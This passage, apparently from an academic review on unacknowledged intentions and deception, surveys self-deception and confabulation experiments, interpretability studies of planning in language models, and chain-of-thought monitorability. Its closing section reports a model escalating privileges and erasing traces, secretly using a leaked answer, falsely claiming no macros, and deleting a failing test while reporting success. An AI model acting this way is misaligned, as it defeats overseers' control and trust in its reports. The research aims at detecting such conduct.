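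Mele objects that a person's body might react to a familiar voice even if the person has no belief about whose voice it is. Another team found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances, so the listeners may have registered only that the voice was familiar. Sackeim and Gur reply that if only people's own reports count as evidence of what they believe, no experiment could ever find an unconscious belief. The warning is fair, but Mele's objection does not depend on a rule that strict. The evidence for an unconscious belief would be more convincing if the belief also influenced people's choices, not only their skin responses.

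*Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) reports the best-known experiment, which tested action as well as belief. Thirty-eight undergraduates kept a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could tolerate it, once before exercise and once after. The Stanford University News Service reports that they thought the study was about how rapid changes in temperature affect heart rate. Before the second trial, some were told that people with a long life expectancy tolerate cold water better after exercise, and others were told the opposite. Their tolerance changed in the direction they had been told went with a long life, and most denied having tried to change it.

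Quattrone and Tversky argued that many of the volunteers believed they had not tried to change their tolerance, but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele accepts that many did try and that their denials were sincere, but he sees no need for the second belief. He thinks their desire for a good diagnosis and their belief that a change in tolerance would be evidence of one are enough to explain what they did. He compares them to Ann, who enrols in law school because she wants her parents' love but does not know that this is her reason. Most people also think they cannot control how much pain they can stand, which would make it easy for the volunteers to overlook their own effort.

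This reply comes close to accepting an unacknowledged intention. If the volunteers kept an arm in the water longer to get a good result, they acted with an intention in the sense that matters for deception, even if no part of them believed they did. However, that intention was to change their tolerance. Their false belief that they had not tried to do so could result from ordinary bias, without a further intention to deceive themselves.

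A simpler explanation is that they did not try. A student who assumes that he is healthy, and hears that healthy people tolerate more cold after exercise, may expect the water to hurt less and so feel less pain. Howard Rachlin and Marvin Frankel, commenting on Mele, predict that hypochondriacs would shift in the unhealthy direction because they value being ill. But hypochondriacs presumably expect to be ill, so that result would fit both explanations. A better test would be to show some volunteers conclusive evidence that their hearts are healthy before the second trial. If they were trying to get a good diagnosis, they would no longer have a reason to change their tolerance, but if expectation was responsible, the change should remain.

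The second experiment in the same paper supports the idea that people seek favourable signs. Quattrone and Tversky gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters decide elections. More of them said they would vote when the theory made their own vote a sign that like-minded people would vote too, although their vote had the same causal effect under both theories. This makes it more plausible that the volunteers in the cold-water experiment were seeking a favourable sign, but does not show whether they hid that aim from themselves.

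### Misleading others while deceived oneself

The biologist Robert Trivers thinks self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others, an idea central to the evolutionary theory he presented in a 2011 paper with the psychologist William von Hippel. Shifty eyes, sweaty palms and a croaky voice can give away someone who knows he is lying, but someone who believes his own story won't show these signs.

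Mele points out that Trivers's account does not require self-deceivers to keep a hidden belief in the truth. Such a belief would not help, and it might cause the signs that self-deception is supposed to remove, just as skin responses supposedly gave away Gur and Sackeim's listeners. If self-deception evolved to make people more convincing, it would work better by making them lose track of the truth.

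Wehofsits sees a conceptual problem in Trivers's theory. In her view, deceiving others requires consciously intending to deceive them and being aware that one does not believe what one is trying to get them to believe. So the more completely people deceive themselves, the less they can be deceiving anyone else about the same matter, because they are merely passing on their own distorted belief. Wehofsits argues that von Hippel and Trivers avoid a contradiction only by using "deception" in two senses, one for conscious deception and one for misleading people sincerely.

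Her solution is that self-deception and deception of others can support each other if they alternate. For example, someone deceives herself into thinking she is highly intellectual, and then has to admit that she isn't. She sets out to convince other people that she is. Later she forgets she was deceiving them, hears their praise, and believes it. Dana might have a similar history. She could have hidden the damp deliberately at the first few viewings, repeated that the house was dry until she believed it, and kept up her arrangements afterwards.

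That history explains how Dana could have become sincere, but not why she still leaves the wall uncovered for buyers who have read the survey. If she retained no information about the damp, she would have no reason to treat those buyers differently. Wehofsits also assumes that the intention to deceive must be conscious, which is the point in dispute. If the intention can be unacknowledged, Dana could sincerely say the house is dry and still deceive her buyers, provided a belief about the damp continued to guide her.

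Later experiments tested whether people convince themselves in order to convince others. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, offered 306 people a bonus for writing persuasively about a man called Mark. Some had to present him as likeable, some as unlikeable, and the rest gave whatever impression they had formed. Before writing, they watched short videos of his behaviour and could stop whenever they liked. The videos went from good behaviour to bad for some participants and from bad to good for others. Participants who had been assigned a view stopped sooner if the early videos supported it. Their own opinions of Mark also shifted towards that view, which made their essays more convincing to other people.

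These writers may have stopped simply because they had enough material. Their opinions would then reflect the videos they had seen, without any plan to fool themselves.

*Deception and self-deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) reports two experiments with a total of 688 people. After a demanding mental task, half of them learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. When the researchers privately asked everyone how they had done, this half was more overconfident than the other. The researchers also gave participants partly random feedback, and those who became more confident because of it were more persuasive. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) found a related effect in a field study of international debating competitions, where organisers assign the sides at random. Debaters came to believe that the facts favoured the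 side they had to argue, although the effect was smaller than in laboratory studies.

The random feedback is good evidence that confidence makes people more persuasive, as Trivers's theory requires. It does not show that overconfidence evolved for that purpose, since confidence might persuade others even if selection favoured it for another reason. The overconfidence may also arise simply because someone preparing to boast about a test thinks about the questions that went well.

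In all three persuasion studies, people knew that they were going to try to persuade someone. They apparently missed the effect on their own beliefs, and a motive can explain that without a hidden intention, as it can for the women who doubted the article about caffeine. The cold-water experiment provides the best evidence of an unacknowledged intention, because keeping an arm in cold water for longer takes effort, but even there the volunteers' aim was to get a good diagnosis. None of these experiments tested for an unacknowledged intention to mislead someone else. To test for one, researchers would have to change what the other person already knew, as happened at Dana's viewings, and see whether people adjusted their conduct while still denying that they were hiding anything.

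## Experiments on human goals that people cannot report

Many of the students in the cold-water experiment probably made an effort that they sincerely denied making. Psychologists have also looked for goals people cannot report when they have no obvious reason to deceive themselves, such as when moving a hand, working on a puzzle or responding to a hypnotist. Other experiments show that people often give the wrong reasons for what they do. A person can be wrong about her reasons without having a hidden goal, though writers sometimes treat these two kinds of result as one.

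### When people decide to move

*Do We Have Free Will?* (Libet, 1999) describes an experiment to find out when volunteers first became aware of wanting to flex a wrist. The volunteers watched a spot of light that circled a screen once every 2.56 seconds, and after each movement they said where the spot had been when they first felt the wish to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that precedes voluntary movements. Libet averaged the recordings from 40 movements at a time because the readiness potential only shows up reliably in an average of many recordings.

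To check the volunteers' timing, Libet gave them weak electrical pulses on the hand at random moments, and they reported the pulses about 50 milliseconds too early. Correcting for this error moves the average time of the wish from 200 to 150 milliseconds before the movement, about 400 milliseconds after the readiness potential began. The readiness potential came before the wish in all nine volunteers. Libet concluded that the brain starts voluntary actions unconsciously, and that once a person becomes aware of the wish to act, she can only veto the action. On this reading, people routinely have intentions that they cannot yet report.

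Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offer a different explanation of the early brain activity. They model activity in the motor system as a quantity *x* that changes slightly at each moment:

change in *x* = (*I* − *kx*) × length of the moment + random noise

*I* is a weak, constant push that comes from having agreed to move at some point soon, and *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away. The push brings *x* close to a threshold, and the person moves once random fluctuations carry it over.

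Since *x* drifts up and down gradually, it has usually been rising for a while before it crosses the threshold. Researchers average only recordings that end in a movement, aligned at the moment of moving, so the average can show a steady build-up even if the brain was not preparing to move.

Schurger and colleagues fitted the model's parameters to how long their volunteers waited before moving, and the same parameters closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential. They then interrupted volunteers with clicks at random times and asked them to press a button as fast as possible after each click. If activity is always drifting, the fastest responses should come when it is already near the threshold. The fastest third of responses did follow a build-up that began before the click, even though the volunteers could not predict the click.

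In this model, the decision to move happens when activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement. People say they became aware of the decision at roughly that time, so there may be no period in which they have decided without knowing it. Schurger and colleagues claim only that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous activity.

Later evidence mostly counts against Libet's reading but does not establish the accumulator model. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, sometimes played a tone while people were waiting to move. When participants heard it, they had to stop and say whether they had been preparing to move. The early readiness potential was about the same whether they said yes or no. A clear build-up appeared only before tones that came too late for them to stop. This fits a version of the accumulator model, but Gavenas and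 colleagues think people more likely based their answers at least partly on some other brain signal.

By contrast, *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) found that brain activity became less variable from trial to trial before people acted on their own initiative, which suggests a consistent preparation process. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (2023) describes the evidence for random fluctuations as only indirect so far.

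Another problem is that the times people report using the clock vary widely. Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues (2023), in *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?*, confirm that the readiness potential begins before people say they intended to move. But in the experiments they review, the average reported time ranges from 74 to about 355 milliseconds before the movement, and asking about an "urge" instead of an "intention" changes the answers. They conclude that the time of conscious intention is still elusive.

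Some experimental evidence also supports Mele's warning against generalising from arbitrary choices like these. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019) reports a clear readiness potential before arbitrary choices but no significant one before deliberate choices, though the evidence that it was absent was inconclusive. *The performance of mind* (2026) points out that Libet's volunteers had consciously decided to move before any of the activity he measured. At most, they were briefly unaware of when they would carry out a plan they could have described if asked.

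### Goals set off by words

Research on goal priming seems closer to Dana's case, because it concerns goals that last for minutes and change how people behave. Priming means exposing people to a word or picture that affects what they do next. In 2001, John Bargh and colleagues had students complete a word puzzle containing either words about achievement, such as "strive" and "attain", or neutral words. The students who saw the achievement words did better on later puzzles. In other experiments in the same paper, primed students were more likely to carry on after being told to stop, and to return to a task after an interruption. Bargh and colleagues concluded that the words had activated a goal of performing well without the students knowing it.

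People pursuing a goal would be expected to persist and to return to an interrupted task. Both behaviors would be hard to explain if the words had only made certain ideas come to mind more easily. But the effect may not be real. A 2016 meta-analysis by Evan Weingarten and colleagues pooled 133 studies in which people saw words related to an action or a goal. The average effect was small, about a third of a standard deviation, and there was little sign that unpublished failures had inflated it. Effects were larger when people valued the goal.

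Direct replications have been less successful. Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, repeated the achievement experiment with 98 people and found no effect, with the averages pointing the other way. Bargh and colleagues had reported a stronger effect after a five-minute delay, so Harris and colleagues added one in a second experiment with 66 people, and again found no effect.

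The disagreement has continued over workplace studies. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* (2021) argues that these studies were too small and that positive results were more likely to be published. Latham, Chen and colleagues defend the effect in *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* (2023), citing an earlier meta-analysis that found a moderate effect on behaviour at work and an independent check that found publication bias had made little difference to that result. But a meta-analysis is only as good as the studies in it, whereas a direct replication doesn't depend on which earlier results were published. The failed replications are therefore a good reason to doubt the original finding, even if some other primes work.

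These doubts do not apply to every kind of priming. *Priming of Social Distance?* (2012) notes that people recognise "nurse" as a word more quickly just after reading "doctor", and that hundreds of laboratories have replicated such effects. But these effects concern how quickly people recognise words, so they do not show that priming can make people pursue a goal.

Even if Bargh and colleagues were right, their students might have been able to report their goals. A student working hard at a puzzle would probably say, correctly, that she was trying to do well. She would be unaware only that words on an earlier page had made her try harder. To find an unreportable goal, researchers would have to ask people what they were trying to do, as well as whether they had noticed the words.

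### Hypnosis and cold control

Under hypnosis, people do things that seem purposeful but say they did not do them on purpose. According to Zoltán Dienes and Josef Perner's cold control theory, they do intend these actions but mistakenly believe they don't. *Strategies that reduce Stroop interference* (2022) gives the example of a suggestion that a mosquito is buzzing nearby. The subject intends to imagine the buzzing and does so. Ordinarily she would also be aware of this intention, but under hypnosis she thinks she isn't doing anything deliberate, so the buzzing seems to come from outside her.

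Since the theory shares Rosenthal's account of what makes a state conscious, it implies that hypnotised people regularly act on unconscious intentions.

The Stroop task provides some evidence that hypnotic responses involve real control. In this task, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, and they are slower when the word names a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. This interference shrinks for some highly suggestible people after a suggestion that the words will look like meaningless symbols. Ignoring a word usually takes effort, so these people seem to be controlling their attention or their eyes, even if it doesn't feel that way to them.

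Most theories of hypnosis accept that much, so the distinctive claim of cold control needs a different test. If hypnotic responding depends on being wrong about one's intentions, people who are slow to notice their intentions should respond more readily. In 2016 Peter Lush, Peter Naish and Dienes tested this with Libet's clock. Highly hypnotisable people reported a later awareness of their intention to move than less hypnotisable people did, while experienced meditators reported an earlier one. In 2013 Dienes and Sam Hutton used magnetic pulses to disrupt a region at the front of the brain that they thought helped people judge their own mental states accurately. Participants then responded more strongly to suggestions. The theory predicts both results, but the first depends on a clock that may not measure awareness well, and disrupting the front of the brain could affect much more than thoughts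 about intentions.

Rival theories can explain many of the same facts. Dissociated control theory, as *Brain Functional Correlates of Resting Hypnosis and Hypnotizability* (2024) describes it, attributes hypnosis to a breakdown in communication between the systems that control behaviour and those that monitor it. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* (2019) discusses two other approaches. Sociocognitive theories explain hypnotic experiences by ordinary expectations, motivation and strategies such as directing attention, with no mechanism specific to hypnosis. Response set theory holds that all behaviour is unintentional and that people form the illusion of having intended it afterwards. If so, people are mistaken whenever they report having intended an action, and hypnotised people who deny having intended theirs are correct.

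Cold control theory is the clearest model of how a person could sincerely deny an intention that guides her skilfully. But the hypnotised subject knows what she has been asked to experience and can report it. She is wrong only about whether she is causing it herself. Dana denies the purpose of what she is doing, so cold control theory could explain her case only if it also applied to purposes that nobody has suggested to the person.

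### People who give the wrong reasons

The best-known evidence that people misunderstand their own choices comes from a 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They asked shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one furthest to the right and only 12% the one furthest to the left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would.

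Patients with a divided brain provide a more dramatic example. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, which leaves the two halves of the brain largely unable to share information. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to one such patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. When he then picked matching pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. They asked him why, and he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow.

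Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false explanation without intending to mislead anyone. Experiments on choice blindness seemed to show that healthy people do it too. In the first, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked for their reasons. On three of 15 occasions, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the face they had rejected. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) reports that 87% of the swaps went undetected at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Some people praised features that only the rejected face had. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* (2018), the reasons people gave for swapped and real choices were equally certain, specific and emotional. *Memory impairment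 is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014) notes that other researchers have reported the effect with consumer products, moral opinions and descriptions of people's own symptoms.

These figures count a swap as undetected if the person didn't mention it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people noticed swaps but said nothing. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between pairs of colour photographs on a computer, which showed them the photograph they hadn't chosen eight times. They mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30 pairs. They identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned, and rarely picked a pair that hadn't been swapped. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they didn't mention, as pupils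 do when people are surprised.

Many participants said they had thought they pressed the wrong key or that the computer had made a mistake. Ten people never mentioned a swap, and nine of them had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten admitted inventing reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. They knew they had chosen the other picture, so they were not confabulating in the usual sense.

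The second experiment's result was less clear. It used black-and-white photographs of faces, which are closer to the original materials, and its 23 participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned. Their pupils widened even at swaps that they neither mentioned nor identified later. Grassi and colleagues think people had noticed many of these and then forgotten, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. But a widened pupil doesn't prove that someone was aware of a swap, just as a skin response didn't prove that Gur and Sackeim's listeners believed a voice was their own. Grassi and colleagues also didn't use a card trick, and people may be less willing to doubt a photograph that someone has just handed them. Their study shows that earlier figures probably exaggerate choice blindness, but not that the effect is never real.

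### Why a wrong reason need not conceal an intention

Together, these experiments are good evidence that people can be sincerely wrong about why they did something, even if choice blindness is less common than it seemed. They are much weaker evidence that people act on intentions they cannot report. The shoppers show why the first claim does not imply the second. The position of the stockings influenced them, but they were not trying to choose the pair on the right. If the experimenter had guaranteed that the right-hand pair would be chosen anyway, they would still have had their reason for choosing, which was to pick out the best stockings. They misreported a cause of their choice, but they had no hidden intention to report.

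Choice blindness doesn't involve a hidden intention either. People knew which face they were choosing and that they were trying to pick the more attractive one. If they later defended the other face sincerely, they were mistaken about what they had chosen.

The divided-brain patient is the strongest candidate for an intention that a person cannot report. Something in him matched the shovel to the snow, as the task required, but he could not explain this in words. It is unclear, though, whether the intention belonged to the patient as a whole, because the surgery had cut it off from much of what he knew. Bayne could say about it what he says about the anarchic hand. The patient could also still communicate the intention without words, since his left hand could point to the correct answer. In that respect he resembles the poker player who lost her speech to a stroke.

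If people often misreport their reasons, Dana's sincere statement that the wardrobe suits the room is weak evidence about why she moved it, but that does not show that she had a hidden aim. The experiments on stockings and photographs were designed to test whether people's explanations were accurate, not what other goals they might have had, so they had no equivalent of the comparison between Dana's informed and uninformed buyers.

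## Plan-like states inside neural networks

The psychologists had to infer hidden goals from what people did and said, but researchers can look for a goal in a neural network's activations, change it, and see whether the output changes to match. The best-known studies concern rhymes, chess moves and a box-pushing game rather than lies, but they help show how far a state inside a network can function as a plan when nobody has written the plan down.

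### How Claude 3.5 Haiku finds a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to improvise, as a model that produces one token at a time could, by starting the second line with whatever sounded natural and choosing a rhyme only at the last word.

The researchers traced which features contributed to "rabbit" and found an important group active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", and these later promoted the final word. The researchers also traced the word "like" back to the "rabbit" features, through features for making comparisons. The model seemed to be choosing words that would lead up to its ending.

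To test this, they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, and the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and inserted "green", a feature they had found in another poem. This changed the final word only if they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. For example, a line that had originally ended in "the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

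"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems it investigated. The paper's interpretability tool may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

### Networks that play games

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues had already found something similar in chess, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied the neural network in Leela Chess Zero without the program that normally searches through possible moves. On its own, the network chooses a move in one forward pass. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

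The researchers mainly used activation patching. They ran the network on a chess puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different best move, then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original. If the network became less confident in the correct move, the activations that were replaced had held information it needed. The square the player would move to after the opponent's reply mattered unusually often. Patching it lowered the odds of the correct immediate move by about as much as a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The network therefore chose its move partly because of what that move would make possible later.

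Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. But according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), learned priors can override the look-ahead, so the network may work out a good continuation and still play a different move.

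The clearest evidence of a whole plan comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how it works. They trained probes to predict from its activations where it would step next and which way it would push each box. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, the agent started with an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked.

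Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to its activations for squares on the short route, and a pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. Depending on which layer they changed, the agent itself took the long route in 90% to 99% of tests, and pushed a box along the long route in 56% to 81%. Patterns from untrained probes succeeded in 4% to 34%.

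### Which roles of a plan these states play

The table applies four of the roles in Bratman's theory to these findings.

| Role | Rhyme | Chess | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles what to do | Partly: it narrows the ending to a few words | Not shown: other learned habits can override it | Partly: the plan steers later moves, but the agent can change it |
| Keeps it settled | For one line | No: the network sees each position afresh | Unclear: the researchers renewed part of their change at every step |
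| Leads to means | Yes: it shapes the words before the rhyme | Partly: a later move affects the choice of an earlier one | Yes: routes connect boxes to targets |
| Rules out conflicting options | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown: the agent drops routes that fail, which is different |

Exclusion is hard to demonstrate in the rhyme study because anything that makes "like" more probable makes other words less probable. The line would change in the same way whether the model had ruled out an alternative or another word had only become more probable. Better evidence would be a phrase that the model would otherwise very probably have used and dropped only because it led away from "rabbit", as Dana dropped her usual advice about clearing a room.

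A plan for a rhyme also differs greatly from a policy of deceit, because it lasts for about seven words and its goal is to produce a word, not to influence another person's belief. None of these three studies tests for anything like Dana's switch to the bookcase or her different treatment of informed buyers. Even the chess network, which must anticipate an opponent's moves, does not need to represent what that opponent believes.

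The rhyme study undermines one argument that models cannot deceive intentionally, which is that a system producing one word at a time can't work toward a goal. A spontaneous lie needs little more than a goal that guides the next few words. Researchers would still have to show that the goal can be to make someone believe something false.

### Whether these are plans or learned associations

A sceptic could say that Claude 3.5 Haiku has only learned which words tend to go together. Its training text contained many couplets, so a line ending in "grab it" makes "rabbit" likely to appear later, and words like "rabbit" often follow "like a". On this reading, the features at the line break are a forecast of the text rather than an aim.

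The interventions answer part of this objection. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out that a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is easy to predict but needs no plan. Probes can also detect information that a network never uses. Hanna and Ameisen therefore say that a model is planning only if an internal state causes it to write a particular later word and also to write something that prepares for that word. Haiku's "rabbit" features meet both conditions.

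A simpler example is the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an" if it is going to say "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, and only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably got such cases right. Turning off its features for the planned word made it worse at choosing "an". Those features might have resembled the ones for "an", so the researchers also boosted them while holding the model's other features fixed. The effect was then much weaker, which suggests that the planned word influences the choice of article through intermediate steps.

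The sceptical reading fits smaller models better. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme, the larger ones often produced it, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the line-break result in four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. In one, inserting a word at the line break made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not redirect the rhyme. When he replaced that model's entire state at the line break with the state from a poem with a different rhyme, the rhyme changed in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he left the state alone. Jacopin does not think this refutes the original study, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is much larger. Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language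 Models*, likewise conclude that a small model improvises the poem that Haiku plans, though the small model sometimes plans when writing code.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this, since it reports planning in all 23 open models tested, some with only a billion parameters. In most of these models, however, the intervention worked when applied to the last word of the first line and had little effect at the line break. Making the stored state for "pain" more like the one for "sick" might only change which word the model later looks back at to find a rhyme.

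The result of another of their tests is harder to dismiss. They removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to complete the remaining text. It supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the earlier words had been leading towards that rhyme. Many models may therefore prepare for a rhyme without storing a plan at the line break. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, found information about the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it.

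Even in Haiku, the interventions show only what the state does, and it may still be a learned association. On Bratman's view, what the state does is the important question, because a state can play the role of a plan however the agent acquired it. Training to predict the next word may also reward some planning. A commenter in the online discussion *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* notes that a model has to anticipate "astronomer" to predict the "An" before it.

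A better way to distinguish a plan from a fixed association would be to block the model's usual wording, such as "like", and see whether it finds another way to reach "rabbit". In the sample poems with "rabbit" inserted, one line described "the path of a lone white rabbit", while another compared the pages of a book to a hopping rabbit. The model can evidently reach the same word in different ways, but the researchers did not block one to see whether it would switch to another.

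### How much a model can work out without writing

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and each can use only what earlier layers have computed. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that this strictly limits how many reasoning steps a model can take without writing. To continue reasoning after the last layer, the model has to write a token and begin another forward pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that long chains of reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before, must pass through the written text.

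The number of steps a model can plan in one pass depends partly on its training. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tests whether models can discover multi-step strategies without being shown the intermediate steps. They discover strategies with more steps than earlier work had suggested, but models trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems can plan much further, at least 15 steps ahead in one pass.

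*Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) uses a task in which a model must trace a path back through a network of points, link by link. Models trained only on the final answer managed a few steps, but those also trained to represent each intermediate step in their activations managed several times as many.

Newer models also seem to need written reasoning less. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without writing when initial training has improved their text prediction, and that some design changes also help. OpenAI expects this to make models harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers already see less visible reasoning in OpenAI's Astra. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for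 chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, a design that reuses its layers and so can fit more steps into each pass.

But deception doesn't have to take many steps. Dana's conduct could follow from a short rule to cover the wall if the buyers haven't read the survey. A model could apply such a rule again in every answer without ever writing it down. The limit on unwritten reasoning matters more for an elaborate scheme whose later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

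### Whether a state rebuilt at every pass can be a commitment

Any intention a language model had could persist from one token to the next, even though the model runs a new forward pass for each, because later passes can use activations from earlier tokens. For example, Haiku's "rabbit" features are active only at the line break, yet they influence the last word of the next line.

Maar and colleagues found part of the mechanism in the model Gemma2 9B. Two of its attention heads, components that bring information forward from earlier tokens, attended to the end of the first line throughout the second. When the researchers copied only the output of these two heads from a steered run into an unsteered one, they reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect in the four couplets they examined. The model was using a state stored at the end of the first line as it generated the second.

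Unlike a person's intention, this stored state cannot be revised. Later text does not alter the activations at an earlier token, so later passes can only use, ignore or outweigh the old state. Jacopin's *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) describes something similar within a single pass, where small models commit to an answer in early layers and no later layer corrects it, even when it is wrong. That is more rigid than Bratman's notion of stability, which allows for reconsideration.

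A model's activations do not persist between separate conversations. Unless the system has saved notes, only the trained network remains, and it may arrive at the same aim again. Imagine that Tom, an estate agent, forgets his decision every night and decides afresh each morning to hide the damp in a house he is selling. He intends to deceive the buyers at every viewing, but he has no plan for the week. A model could be like Tom, in which case its lack of a lasting state would count against its having a long-term policy of deceit, but not against its having intentionally misled a particular user.

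Researchers could test for commitment within one conversation by varying when they give the model a weak reason to tell the truth. The reason should be just strong enough to change the model's choice if it comes before the model has started to mislead the user. If the reason comes later, a model that decides afresh each time should still switch to telling the truth, whereas a committed one should keep misleading the user. But a model might also keep misleading the user just to stay consistent with what it had already written. To rule that out, researchers would have to keep the text the same and alter only the stored state.

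## Cases in which a model's internal signals and written reasoning diverge

Claude Mythos Preview provides a closer parallel to Dana than rhyme planning, which deceives nobody. Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners in April 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its abilities and safety tests, describes a few episodes in which the model broke a rule and then covered it up. The text the model wrote at the time was more innocent than what the researchers found in its activations.

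### How researchers read and change activations

Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many simpler patterns, called features. Researchers name each feature after the text that activates it most strongly, so one that responds to passages about people hiding what they have done might be labeled "concealment". That feature may also be active when the model is only reading about concealment, or writing a story in which a character hides something. When Anthropic searched records of the model's training for suspicious features, it had to remove groups of records for this reason.

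As in the rhyme study, researchers can test whether a feature affects behavior by steering, which means adding it to the model's activations or subtracting it. In one session, Mythos Preview searched for login credentials that nobody had given it. When the researchers subtracted a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model kept to ordinary methods. Adding the feature also reduced the searching, because the model began to refuse the task as unsafe. Anthropic thinks such features represent both the forbidden act and its badness, so a weak signal can lead the model to consider the act, while a strong one deters it. An active feature for rule-breaking therefore doesn't prove that the model is inclined to break a rule.

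Other steering experiments suggest that written reasoning affects what the model does. Adding patterns associated with calm made Mythos Preview deliberate less in writing and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Patterns associated with frustration had the opposite effect.

The activation verbaliser is an earlier version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic trained to summarise the activations at a single token in words. As with the translations in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the summaries can contain invented details. Anthropic treats a concept as present if it recurs in the summaries of different tokens. This guards well against random inventions but poorly against a consistent bias, because a verbaliser that has learned how stories of wrongdoing usually go might supply the same guilty motive every time.

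### Two cover-ups and two attempts to fool a grader

In the first cover-up, Mythos Preview needed to edit files it had no permission to change. After a long search, it found a way to gain privileges it should not have had and arranged for the traces to disappear afterwards.

In the second case, the model's instructions forbade it to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran too broad a search, and the answer appeared in the results. The model told no one, submitted the leaked number as its own estimate, and deliberately gave a wider margin of error than it needed.

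Anthropic found two further episodes in training records. In one, the model had to complete a task without using macros or scripts. It used macros anyway and added a line to its program whose only function was to state that it had used none. In the other, it had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its repair broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, then reported that all five tests passed without mentioning the deletion.

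| Episode | What the model wrote | What appeared only in its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the traces | Its method was "sneaky"; removing the traces would keep later file comparisons clean | "cleanup to avoid detection" |
| Using the leaked answer | It had seen the answer unintentionally; the error range should look "tight but not implausibly tight" | "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth" |
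| Claiming to have used no macros | Only the false statement in the program | "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" |
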